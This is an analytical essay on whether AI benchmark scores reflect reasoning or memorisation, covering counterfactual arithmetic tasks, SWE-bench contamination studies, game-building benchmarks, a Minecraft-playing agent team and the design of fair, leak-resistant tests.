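*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 tasks, each in its usual form and with altered rules. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the number after 8 is written 10. In ordinary arithmetic, 45 + 37 = 82. In base 9, the 5 and the 7 make one nine with three left over, so the last digit is 3, the 1 carries, and the answer is 83. Anyone who understands carrying can do both sums, but the models' accuracy dropped sharply in the unfamiliar bases, in some cases from nearly perfect to nearly zero. They did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11.

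The models might have misunderstood the instruction, so the researchers also asked them easier questions, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually answered these correctly. Showing it up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap between the bases but did not close it.

Another of the 11 tasks resembles the pelican test. The models wrote code to draw an object, then code to draw it upside down or on its side without using built-in rotation commands. As a check, they also had to draw a line at the top of the picture and move it with the object. In the published examples, GPT-4 moved the line correctly but left a house and a penguin upright, and its transformed cake and unicorn were barely recognisable.

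In the study by Wu and colleagues, models that did better on the familiar tasks usually did better on the altered ones too, so the researchers advised against dismissing scores on standard tests.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 word problems from GSM8K into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. For example, a question about 6 trays of 12 bread rolls might become one about 8 trays of 15. Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. Contamination would explain this, but so would the originals being slightly easier by chance. All the models answered the same 100 originals, so the 21 results are not independent. For GPT-4o, one of the stronger models, the drop was negligible.

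Adding an irrelevant remark to a question caused the largest drops in accuracy, up to 65%. If a question about 72 rolls mentions that five of them are smaller than the rest, a model that treats the remark as relevant subtracts five and answers 67. This is a real weakness, but the original question didn't require the model to ignore a distraction, so the drop is weak evidence of whether the model had memorised that question.

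*Recitation over Reasoning* (April 2025) reported similar results with newer models. Subtly changing the conditions of simple, classic problems in Chinese reduced leading models' performance by more than half in some cases. Such questions can be ambiguous, because a model might reasonably read a changed condition as a typo. The researchers recognise this and say that any remedy should avoid making models too strict about typos.

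Models have since become much better at mathematics. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports that Inkling-Small, a fairly small model, solved 95.5% of the problems in AIME 2026, a contest for strong secondary-school students with far harder questions than GSM8K's. This result doesn't show how the model would handle an altered version of a classic problem, but the scores from 2023 and 2024 are a poor guide to current models.

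### Locating bugs without the code

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 public Python projects, including Django, a toolkit for building websites. A model receives the project's code and a description of the bug, called an issue, and hidden tests check its repair. The original repairs are public, so a model may have seen them in training.

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models only the issue and the project's name, without the code, and asked which file needed to change. The averages below come from the scores in their chart.

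| Source of the bugs | Average of the ten models | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 76% |
| Other tasks from the full SWE-bench | 64% | 69% |
| Newer bugs from the same projects | 50% | 59% |
| Popular projects outside SWE-bench | 50% | 55% |

(The researchers' summary puts the highest score on outside projects at 53%, but their chart shows 56% for Claude 4 Opus.)

A model that had read a lot about Django could often guess which file contains a bug without seeing the code or remembering that particular bug, as could someone who has used Django for years. Liang and colleagues think the models benefited both from knowing these 12 projects and from remembering particular bugs. The averages better support remembering particular bugs, because the models did no better on newer bugs from the same projects than on bugs from other popular projects. Familiarity with the projects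 apparently gave them little advantage.

Older issues might have been easier because they contained more clues. To check, the researchers removed every issue that mentioned a file path or an import statement, which names another part of the code. The average gap between SWE-bench Verified and the newer bugs grew from 17 points to about 20. Some of the gap could still come from projects reorganising their files after the models' training data was collected, which would make the answers for newer bugs harder to guess correctly.

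### Measuring copied code

Liang and colleagues also measured how closely models reproduced the published repairs. They deleted the functions that a repair had changed, gave the model the issue and the rest of the file, and asked it to write the missing functions. They then measured the share of five-token runs in its answer that also appeared in the real repair. For Claude 4 Opus, the share was 35% on SWE-bench Verified, 18% on newer bugs from the same projects and 14% on outside projects. Any two correct versions of a function will share some code, so the 35% needs to be compared with the other two figures. For o3-mini, the share was below 4% on all three, so models evidently differ a lot in how much they reproduce.

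In a further test, the researchers showed models only the code that came just before a repair and asked them to continue. o3-mini reproduced at least one repaired passage exactly in 12% of tasks, and Claude 4 Opus did so in 32%. This is weaker evidence of copying, because a good programmer could guess some short repairs, and the researchers did not run the test on newer bugs for comparison.

Researchers could measure a Minecraft clone the same way, by counting the passages it shares with public clones. They would also need a baseline, such as the overlap between clones that people wrote independently.

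### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove faulty tasks from an earlier set. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026, partly because many faulty tasks remained, according to *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026). Engineers reviewed 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests required a particular function name that the issue never mentioned, and others checked for features that nobody had requested.

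The second reason was contamination, and the faulty tests make its effects easier to see. One Django task requires a new option called `edit_only`, which the issue does not clearly request. A programmer who had never seen Django's actual fix could repair the bug and still fail the tests. GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that Django had added such an option around version 4.1 or 4.2. It solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

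OpenAI then had GPT-5 prompt three models for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they had memorized. All three reproduced details of some tasks. Given only the ID of one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the issue and the fix, including the correct line numbers. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check for that and reviewed the strongest examples by hand. The published examples prove that these models had been trained on some of the tasks, but not how many points this added to their scores.

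OpenAI's reviewers considered the tests or descriptions seriously flawed in 59.4% of the 138 problems, or 82 of the full 500. Thinking Machines lists a score of 95.0% for Claude Fable 5, which would mean that it failed only 25 tasks and so passed at least 57 of the 82 flawed ones. Fable 5 may have guessed some of the missing details from the surrounding code, but it is hard to believe that it guessed them all.

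OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer signs of contamination and no model could recite a complete repair. The best scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some of the tests were too strict, while others let incomplete repairs pass, so the faults could lower or raise scores.

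### Disguising a familiar program

The most direct experiment on code is *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, September 2026), which kept the bugs from SWE-bench Verified but disguised the programs that contained them. A translator between the model and the real code changed the names the model saw, so a class called `QuerySet` might appear as `LedgerSuite`. When the model used a new name in a command, the translator restored the original before running it. The researchers also reworded the issues, reordered functions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing what it did. They ran the projects' tests on the reordered and rewritten versions to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked.

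| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (share of bugs fixed) | 44.6% | 46.8% | 72.8% |
| Reworded issue | no change | no change | −2.0 points |
| New names | −7.4 | −6.4 | −6.0 |
| Rearranged functions | −1.6 | −3.4 | −0.8 |
| Rewritten code | −1.2 | −2.2 | −2.8 |
| All four together | −8.4 | −11.2 | −6.0 |

The score of a fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, fell by 14.4 points, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. None of the four was a leading model by then, so the drop for leading models might be larger or smaller.

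Before this experiment, Chen and colleagues had revealed each issue to the models piece by piece and checked whether the models produced details they hadn't been given. Every model they checked did so on more than 65% of the tasks. Yet no model lost much more than a quarter of its successes when the programs were disguised. Evidently, a model that has seen a task in training doesn't necessarily need to remember it to solve it.

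New names could make bugs harder for anyone to fix, because a programmer learns something from the name `QuerySet` and may be misled by `LedgerSuite`. To test this, the researchers disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model fixed 17.27% of them both with and without the disguise, so the researchers concluded that the disguise had not made the bugs harder.

That control is helpful but small, since the percentage corresponds to only 19 repaired bugs. GPT-5.4-mini lost 24% of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. A similar loss here would have been only four or five bugs, which an experiment of this size could easily miss. The number of actions the model took is better evidence, because the disguise increased it by 76% on the old tasks but only 8% on the new ones. Renaming therefore seems to hinder a model far more when the original names were already familiar.

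The extra work was mostly searching and reading. In one Django task, a model needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but it produced the same repair both times. It therefore didn't need to simply recite an answer in the first case, and it probably hadn't. Familiar names shortened its search, as they would for an experienced Django programmer, and a customer who uses Django would benefit from that familiarity.

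### Familiar puzzles and games

Gemini 3's unprompted use of the ARC-AGI colour code suggests a similar familiarity. ARC Prize (2025) believed exposure to ARC material was helping models solve the puzzles, but was "not precisely sure how much".

Knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle, since the rule usually concerns shapes and positions. A tester could measure how much this knowledge helps by swapping the numbers throughout each puzzle, so that every 3 became a 7, for example. The puzzles would be just as hard as before for someone who had never seen the code, so a lower score would suggest that the model was relying on it.

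Familiar games can also mislead a model. In May 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that both models kept explaining the benchmark's unfamiliar games as versions of Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban and other games they knew. A model that interprets a new game as Tetris will look for the wrong goal. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores four months later show that a newer model could largely overcome this problem, at least with a suitable harness.

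### The case of Inkling Small

Mehta offers Inkling Small, which Thinking Machines released on 30 July 2026, as evidence that public tests leak into training. Small has 276 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, while the company's larger Inkling has 975 billion. *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Small scored 40 on Artificial Analysis' index at release and Inkling scored 41. Small also beat Inkling on several well-known tests, according to its model card.

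| Test | Inkling Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 31.6% | 29.7% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 48.7% | 46.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 40.1% | 36.5% |
| τ³-Banking (tasks for a bank's assistant) | 15.5% | 23.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 20.6% | 43.9% |

Leaked answers alone would not explain this pattern well. Thinking Machines says it trained Small "with a similar recipe" to Inkling, so a leak would probably have reached both models, and larger models generally memorise more of their training data. SimpleQA Verified is also a public test, and a model that had memorised its answers should score far above 20.6%. Some of Small's leads are tiny, such as the 2.3 points on GPQA Diamond, which amount to four or five of its 198 questions.

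Better training explains more of the table. A small model has less room to store facts, which would account for its low SimpleQA score, but it can still learn to reason well. Small came out two weeks after Inkling, and Thinking Machines may have improved its methods in the meantime. But the company may also have given Small more practice on the kinds of questions in these tests. That would raise its reasoning scores without adding many facts, so the table would look much the same.

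Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right from what has been published about the training data. Thinking Machines says only that it used public data, third-party data and synthetic data, which is generated or altered by software. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found "almost nothing of interest" in the documentation for the larger model. The company did catch a different kind of leak. A few of Inkling's solutions on a programming test came from web searches during the test, and the company scored them as zero.

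Artificial Analysis has since replaced or revised all nine tests in its index. On the new version, Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small* lists scores of 10 and 13 for the model's two settings. The larger model's Portuguese-language page, *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Inkling (Xhigh)*, gives it 25. The gap between the two models has grown from one point to at least 12. Preparing Small for the old tests could explain this, but so could the changes to the index, which is now much harder and covers somewhat different work. Small solved 55.1% of the tasks in one version of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and 0.5% in a later version. The larger model may also have run at a higher effort setting.

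Sebastian Raschka, who keeps a gallery of the index's results, warns that scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. The existing data therefore can't show whether Small's lead comes from leaked answers, practice on similar questions or better training. Testing with new questions of the same kind and difficulty as GPQA's would help. If Small kept its lead on them, leaked answers would be very unlikely to explain it, but practice on similar questions still could.

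### When the changed task is also harder

A lower score on an altered task is ambiguous unless the two versions are equally hard, and there may be no objective way to establish that they are. Wu and colleagues point out that base 11 has one more digit to keep track of than base 10, and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. They also asked models for a particular note of a famous tune in an unusual key. Many musicians would recall the tune in its usual key and then shift the note, which takes two steps instead of one. A model that did the same could make more mistakes even if it knew the tune and understood keys.

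Even when the changed task is just as difficult as the original, a drop in performance doesn't prove that the model was reciting stored answers. A touch typist slows down badly on a keyboard with rearranged keys because much of any skill consists of habits that suit the usual conditions, not because the typist had memorised the documents they type at work. Wu and colleagues describe reasoning and reciting as points on a continuum, and the models that searched longer through the disguised Django code seem to have been somewhere between the two.

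An unchanged score can also mislead, because the model might recognise the original task despite the changes, or the altered version might also be common in its training data. In one of Wu and colleagues' tasks, models had to work out the positions of objects on a map. Swapping north and south usually lowered scores less than other changes did, perhaps because some drawing software counts downwards from the top of the picture. PaLM-2 even did better with the directions swapped.

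The same problems would affect an altered Minecraft prompt. A clone in which undermined towers lean and fall is less familiar than the usual game, but it also needs a physics simulation that the usual game doesn't. If a model builds the ordinary clone well and the altered one badly, the added physics may be the reason. A tester could check this by asking the same model to simulate a few falling towers on an empty plain, with no digging, biomes or mention of Minecraft.

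## Game-building tests with fixed tasks and scores

Kobsik objected that nobody had standardised the Minecraft prompt, agreed on a rating scale or controlled the number of attempts. In 2026 several research groups published game-building benchmarks that address these problems. Their results support some conclusions people draw from demos, but also reveal faults that a clip would probably hide.

### GameCraft-Bench

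*GameCraft-Bench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) reports how well seven models built 140 games from written descriptions. The games belong to 15 families, such as platformers, card games and visual novels, and the models had two hours to build each one in the Godot game engine. One description is of a dark-fantasy battle game in which a small, outnumbered squad fights on a grid.

Each description comes with a rubric, a list of up to 24 requirements that the model doesn't see. In the battle game, for example, the player must be able to select a soldier, see where it can move and send it there, and clicks on illegal squares must do nothing. The model submits its game with one to ten recordings of mouse and keyboard input that show what the game can do. The benchmark's software replays each recording in a fresh copy of the game and records video of the screen. An LLM judge, GPT-5.5, then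 scores frames from the video against the rubric. Content and art each count for 35% of the score, while mechanics and the clarity of the display each count for 15%. A game that doesn't start scores zero.

Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 41.46%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 39.49%. The other five models scored between 2.15% and 30.65%. Opus 4.7 did best on mechanics (55.34%) and worst on art (36.86%). Luo and colleagues concluded that models could often make a recognisable mechanic but struggled to build a complete game around it. Equal weights would have raised Opus 4.7's score only to about 44%, so the weights don't explain the low total.

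The instructions for writing rubrics reserve full marks for publishable quality, so a score of 41% does not mean that 41% of the game worked. The rubric for the battle game gives a working mechanic at most half marks if the program draws it with plain shapes. Poor artwork could therefore lower even the mechanics score, so 55% probably understates how well the models built mechanics.

The method is also generous in letting each model choose what to record. For some requirements, only the best recording counts. A recording can also begin in a prepared situation, such as a nearly won battle, without showing that a player could get there. GameCraft-Bench is in effect a strict way of judging demos, because every model has to submit a demo of every game and the same judge looks at them all.

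Luo and colleagues also tested the judge. When it scored the same footage ten times, its scores typically varied by less than one point out of 100. On a small set of games by Kimi K2.6, it scored about 3 points higher than people did on average, and almost 9 points higher for idle games, which largely play themselves. These differences are too small to explain the gap between the best and worst models, but they could matter when comparing the top two. The judge, GPT-5.5, was also scoring its own games.

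### How quickly the scores rose

Those results soon went out of date. In September, the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reported a top score of 75.86 on the benchmark's public leaderboard. In October, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Recursive Game Creator* that GPT-6 Astra scored 71.26 on 45 of the tasks. With a harness that repeatedly plans changes, makes them, plays the game and reviews the result, Astra scored 77.89 after three rounds.

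| Model (same 45 tasks) | Without a refinement harness | After three rounds of refinement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 71.26 | 77.89 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.58 | 71.52 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 42.16 | 58.78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 26.90 | 48.98 |

The three older models' scores come from a different refinement harness, which *Harness-of-Harness* (2026) introduced. The harness's developers also chose the 45 tasks, taking three from each family without considering models' earlier scores on them.

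These scores still can't be compared directly with the June ones. GPT-5.5 scored 39.49 on all 140 tasks in June and 49.58 on the 45 chosen tasks. Weighting every family equally in the June results would raise its score only to about 41.4, leaving roughly 8 points unexplained. The chosen tasks may have been easier, or the two groups may have run the model differently. But Astra leads GPT-5.5 by almost 22 points, so most of that lead is probably real.

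GPT-5.5 with three rounds of refinement did about as well as Astra without any, so a difference in harness could hide a lead of almost 22 points. Scores differed even more for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 2.15 in June, largely because it often failed to submit usable recordings, and 26.90 without refinement on the 45 tasks in a different harness.

The effort setting can matter just as much. Chen, Wu and colleagues also list results from GameASG-Bench, a set of 47 browser games in which a model succeeds only if its game passes every required check. With the same harness, Astra succeeded on 9 games at its "high" setting and 26 at its "ultra" setting. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 24, so the setting determines whether Astra scores well below Opus 5 or slightly above it. The all-or-nothing scoring exaggerates the difference between the settings. Astra's games passed an average of 86.6% of the checks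 that ran them in a browser at "high" and 93.2% at "ultra".

### Whether the games can be finished

GameCraft-Bench allows a recording to start near the end of a game. CEGame-Bench, which *From Code to Playable Systems* (2026) introduced in October, is stricter about this. The paper argues that a successful build doesn't prove a game works, and the benchmark's hidden evaluator plays each game with real input. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, the games reached their endings in only 16% of runs. The tasks were feasible, since versions that engineers built with coding agents scored close to the maximum.

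The 16% covers seven combinations of model and harness, so the best of them may have done considerably better. Astra averaged 71.4 points and Opus 5 averaged 41.5. Scores also depended on the game engine. Opus 5's ranged from 21.9 to 65.7 across engines, and the systems ranked in a different order with each of the five. A good browser game is therefore weak evidence that a model could build the same game in a professional engine such as Unity or Unreal.

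Models do better when they can choose their own tools. *GameXpert-Bench* (2026) gave 15 models 97 written game descriptions and an empty folder, without requiring any particular engine. Opus 5 came first with 79.7. It scored 94.4 for completeness but only 72.0 for richness, and Claude Fable 5 beat it on player experience. The benchmark also tests models on repairing games and on making a series of six changes to a game. On these tasks, models were better at adding explicitly requested features than at finding hidden faults or keeping earlier features working.

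A high score doesn't guarantee that a game is fun, and Luo and colleagues say their benchmark doesn't measure fun. Chen, Wu and colleagues had experts rate successive versions of games made with their harness. The first versions got 1 out of 10 for playability and held the experts' attention for an average of a minute and a half. The third versions got 7 and held it for more than 12 minutes. Yet on GameCraft-Bench, the harness's average score rose only from 72.70 after one round to 77.89 after three. The experts may have played different games from those in the benchmark, but a five-point improvement can apparently accompany a large change in how a game feels to play.

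### Copying a game without seeing its rules

A written description tells a model much of what it needs to know. In *GameReplica*, Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave models a running browser game instead. A model could take screenshots, click, press keys and restart the game, but it couldn't see the code or search the internet. It had two hours to write a working copy and list the rules it had discovered. The researchers used 25 games at five levels of difficulty and ran each model three times on every version.

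LLM judges then scored how well the model's list matched the real rules, how many of those rules its code followed, and how closely the screens matched. The overall score is the average of these three scores.

| Model | Rules in its list | Rules in its code | Appearance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.2 | 67.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26.6 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 43.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.0 | 22.6 | 45.0 | 27.9 |
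| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 13.6 | 31.3 | 17.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 26.4 | 12.8 |
| DeepSeek-Flash | 1.1 | 3.6 | 7.2 | 4.0 |

Every model copied the games' appearance better than their rules. Opus 4.8's copies looked almost identical to the originals, but about a third of the rules were wrong or missing from the code. This is the best evidence so far that a game's convincing appearance can mislead viewers about how it plays.

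GameReplica's judges checked the rules by reading the code, which is not always reliable. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* describes another benchmark, OCTAVE, whose LLM judge also read games' code. That judge agreed with human reviewers on only 149 of the 241 requirements that the reviewers could assess. GameReplica uses a second model to check the first one's verdicts, which should help, but both could still miss a mistake that appears only during play.

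The games are also familiar ones, such as Connect Four, Reversi and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. A model that recognises Connect Four from one screenshot can write most of the rules from memory. That might explain why the models put more rules in their code than in their lists, but the models may just have written incomplete lists.

The difficulty levels partly test whether a model is relying on the familiar version of a game. The upper levels add things that the basic game may not have, such as locks and keys or a limit on the number of moves. Opus 4.8's overall score fell only from 72.1 at the easiest level to 68.6 at the hardest, so it wasn't relying solely on the familiar version. Grok 4.5's fell from 35.9 to 15.5, either because it depended more on familiar rules or because the harder games were too hard for it.

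The researchers used another LLM judge to compare failed attempts with successful ones at the same game. Most of the weaker models' failures began before they had written any of the game. The most common problem was writing scripts to decode a screenshot pixel by pixel instead of looking at the picture. This accounted for 36 of the 60 DeepSeek-Flash failures in the analysis and 23 of Grok's 52. Other models misunderstood the rules or began writing too soon. Grok also often checked its finished copy and wrongly decided that it worked.

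A model that interprets screenshots poorly may still be good at writing games. Kimi K3 scored 12.8 here but 71.3 on GameXpert-Bench, where it had a written description. The harness may explain part of the difference, since Qiao and colleagues ran all six models in Claude Code, which Anthropic makes for its own models. They tried four other harnesses with Opus 4.8, and its overall score varied from 58.2 to 71.6. They didn't compare harnesses for the other models, so GPT-5.5, for example, might have done better in OpenAI's Codex.

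### Blind votes on Minecraft builds

Some tests use public votes to judge what models build. The Coding Love's *This site pits AIs against each other to build Minecraft models* describes MC-Bench, a 2025 site where models write code to build an object in Minecraft, such as a hot dog or a coffee mug. Visitors see two builds and vote for the better one before learning which models made them. MineBench, a 2026 site, works similarly, but its models must give the blocks' three-dimensional coordinates. They can also use a tool that draws boxes and lines, which makes large builds easier.

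As on Arena, the shared prompt and blind vote remove some of the problems with comparing clips on social media. But the models are building sculptures rather than games, so a model could make a beautiful castle from blocks without being able to write the code that lets a player dig through its walls.

MineBench's maker makes the stronger claim that the ranking "highlights which models are clearly 'bench-maxed'", meaning that they score very well on benchmarks but disappoint in real use. A low rank alone can't show this, because a model that does well on mathematics and programming tests but builds poor castles may have inflated scores on those tests, or may just be bad at building castles. To tell the difference, someone would have to measure how useful each model is for real work and check whether MineBench predicts that better than other benchmarks do. Willison's pelicans also seemed to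 track the quality of models for a while, but they mostly stopped doing so.

A laboratory could also prepare for MineBench, since the site lets anyone copy its prompt and run it on any model. Visitors to its arena vote on builds that the site has generated in advance. A thousand votes can establish which of two castles people prefer, but if each model built its castle only once, more votes can't show whether either castle was better than its model usually builds.

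Votes and functional tests can also give different results for complete games. In 3D GameDev Arena, another benchmark in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, models build 3D browser games from text and reference images. Two systems scored 59.8 and 59.4 for how well their games functioned, but blind voters strongly preferred one, rating it 69.24 against 25.86 for the other. The voters evidently cared about something the functional tests didn't measure, so a laboratory that wanted to please customers would need both results.

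This is a point in favour of demos, which show things a checklist leaves out. Demos and scored tests also both show that models can now make attractive, recognisable games from a written request, and that they became much better at it during 2026. But they give different impressions of how complete those games are. A clip usually lasts less than a minute, so viewers can judge the lighting but can't find out whether the game has an ending.

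### The case for new games

The user who tried to reproduce the space game in OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gallery argued for using games to grade models, provided the games are new. Software libraries provide most of what a personal website needs. Programming contests often repeat a few types of puzzle, and much professional programming is hard because the programmer has to know what to build. A new game gives a model less to copy. The model has to invent rules that suit the request, predict what players will try, and handle situations that may arise only after hundreds of turns. It also has to judge what people will find pleasant, which matters in many other uses of AI.

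The difficulty is making sure the game is new, because a model can easily fall back on something familiar. This user kept getting copies of *Asteroids* from OpenAI's prompt, even though it told the model to be creative with the ships. When the user later asked several models for a small dungeon game based on a design document, ChatGPT's map generator only partly worked, and the user suspected it was an imperfect copy of one from a popular tutorial. The game's description therefore has to include something that the obvious template would get wrong.

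The battle game in GameCraft-Bench is new in its details but belongs to a well-known type, and its description names two existing games as inspiration. *GameAnything* (2026) instead tests whether a model can take content from a source such as a picture or a video and add it to an unrelated existing game without breaking what already works. Because the testers can vary the source and the game separately, they can produce many combinations that no developer is likely to have prepared for. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 led the construction part of this benchmark by 24.9 points, a far larger lead than the top models usually have on familiar tests.

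*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* also covers IGMBench, a set of 110 tasks to modify commercial games, 57 of which use the real Minecraft. The best system succeeded at 96.3% of tasks that changed a simple property but only 48.1% of those that changed one of the game's underlying systems. Most of the failed modifications loaded without trouble but then behaved incorrectly. Simple property changes usually follow a template, so the drop fits the argument for new games, although changing a whole system would be harder for anyone.

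### Playing Minecraft

Writing a Minecraft clone and playing the real game are different tests, even when the model does both by writing code. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind put four copies of its Gemini 4 Argon model into a randomly generated world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final enemy. The agents decided how to do it and how to divide the work. They succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

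Each agent controlled its character through Mineflayer, a public library for writing Minecraft bots. The agent wrote a short program, for example to walk somewhere and mine all the iron nearby, then read a text report of the result and wrote another program. The agents shared notes and talked through the game's chat. To find the underground stronghold that leads to the dragon, one agent threw two magical eyes from different places. Each eye flies towards the stronghold, so the agent calculated where the two paths crossed. Its estimate was 43 metres off, after a search that covered more than a kilometre.

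The result is much easier to score than a clone because the game's server recorded the victory. It also tests whether agents can recover from hundreds of mistakes and still pursue the same goal a day later, which a clip of a clone can't show. The agents did this for about $520 at Google's introductory prices.

The dragon is nonetheless a famous target. The MineDojo researchers named it as a long-term goal for AI in 2022, and Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that Gemini knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training. Evidently, this didn't ensure that the agents would use that knowledge when they needed it. Any guide to the game explains that crystals on top of tall pillars keep healing the dragon, but the agents spent more than seven hours in its realm before one of them pointed this out and worked out how to reach the crystals.

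The agents also had advantages over human players. Through Mineflayer, they could detect blocks hidden behind solid rock and read the dragon's internal state, and they played on Easy difficulty. The researchers reported only one run. It was the first they tried, so they didn't pick the best of many. In an earlier project, a single Claude Opus 5 agent defeated the dragon on Normal difficulty, with 37 Minecraft tools that people had written for it. The Gemini agents started with far less help, so the two results don't show which model plays better.

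### Translating a real program

The best evidence that models can handle large programs comes from work that people needed done anyway. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, hundreds of times as many as a typical one-prompt game, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Programmers who depend on Bun will notice if it stops working, so nobody has to judge the result from a clip.

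The project had publicity value for Anthropic, which owns both Claude and Bun. An unsuccessful translation might have attracted less attention. The project also wasn't a one-prompt task, but no laboratory could have prepared a model for it by training it on a few thousand small games.

Translating a program is easier than writing an original one in one important respect, because a correct version already exists. Any difference between the two programs' behavior on the same input is a sign of an error, and the model can keep revising until they match. The old program also defines what every feature should do. A one-line request for Minecraft gives the model nothing comparable to check its work against, unless someone first writes the tests.

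## What a fair test has to exclude

Mehta says he isn't sure what should replace famous demos as a way to grade models. A replacement would have to rule out the ways a model can produce a good result without the ability viewers want to measure. There are at least six of these, and every safeguard adds expense, takes time or removes some of the immediacy that makes demos popular.

### Six sources of error

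Most obviously, a fair test has to exclude advance knowledge of the task. ARC Prize released a free program that scores 100% on all 25 public games in ARC-AGI-3 by replaying moves that people made. For this reason, according to the paper *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize will never put scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. Keeping a task secret until the model is finished removes this problem, but it prevents outsiders from looking for faults in the test beforehand.

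A secret task can still be too close to a ready-made template. If a tester secretly asks for Minecraft with purple grass, a model can take an ordinary clone and change one colour. To check for this kind of similarity, ARC Prize's developers ask whether one program could solve two of their games and be at most half as long as two separate solutions combined. If it could, the games are probably too similar. By roughly that standard, the purple version is the same game, since one program with a colour switch would produce both. But new games are hard to invent, and ARC Prize's developers often found thinking of them harder than programming them.

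Selective reporting is easier to prevent if the tester fixes the number of attempts in advance and publishes all of them. This takes more work than posting one clip, and most of the results will be dull. ARC Prize's testing policy commits it to publishing a result within 30 days of a model's public release, whether or not the model's maker likes the score. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so luck still affects the score, but averaging over 55 games reduces the effect.

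One model can look better than another because testers gave it a better prompt, a better harness or a larger budget. When GPT-6 Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's score came from a harness that preserves the model's reasoning, while Sol's came from the standard one. TNW had previously published the same comparison without that caveat. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which is still far ahead of Sol, but the popular comparison greatly exaggerated its lead.

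Giving every model the same harness is not necessarily fair either. OpenAI found that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's products do neither, so the test handicapped Sol in a way that customers would not experience. A harness can also give a model an unfair advantage if it contains its builders' knowledge of the test. In a variant of one ARC-AGI-3 game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had built after studying a few of the public games. In another game it scored 0% both ways. ARC Prize now reports results from both a standard harness and one that uses the model maker's own features, which is sensible but doubles the number of runs.

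Budgets are hard to equalise in practice. ARC Prize's policy limits each run on its hidden games to $10,000, but every Astra result ARC Prize published for those games cost more, from about $17,000 to about $50,000.

People who judge a game by first impression reward it for looking finished. Having testers play the game and check specific functions removes this error, but it takes many hours. Testers who also care about appearance can measure it separately.

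The last source of error is that using a test can leak it, because anyone who runs it on a company's model over the internet sends the company the tasks. The tester can retire each task after using it, but then has to keep writing new ones and can't easily compare this year's scores with last year's.

### Rotating, hidden and held-back questions

LiveBench, which Mehta mentions, is designed mainly to prevent memorised answers from inflating scores. *LiveBench* (White, Dooley and colleagues, 2024) describes 1,000 questions on subjects such as mathematics, programming and reasoning. Many use recent material, including news articles and film plots. Each monthly update replaces about a sixth of the questions on average, starting with the oldest and easiest, so the whole set should be replaced in about six months. The researchers publish the newest questions a month late, which keeps about a sixth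 of the test private at any time.

LiveBench also avoids judgement by impression, because every question has a right answer that a program can check. White and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement excludes requests such as writing a travel guide to Hawaii. It would also exclude most of what people admire in a Minecraft clone.

LiveBench's new questions protect it less well against practice on a whole family of tasks. One of its tasks is the zebra puzzle, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out each person's food, nationality and hobby. A program generates these puzzles, so a laboratory could generate its own and train a model on them. Next month's questions would then resemble the practice puzzles even though nobody had leaked them.

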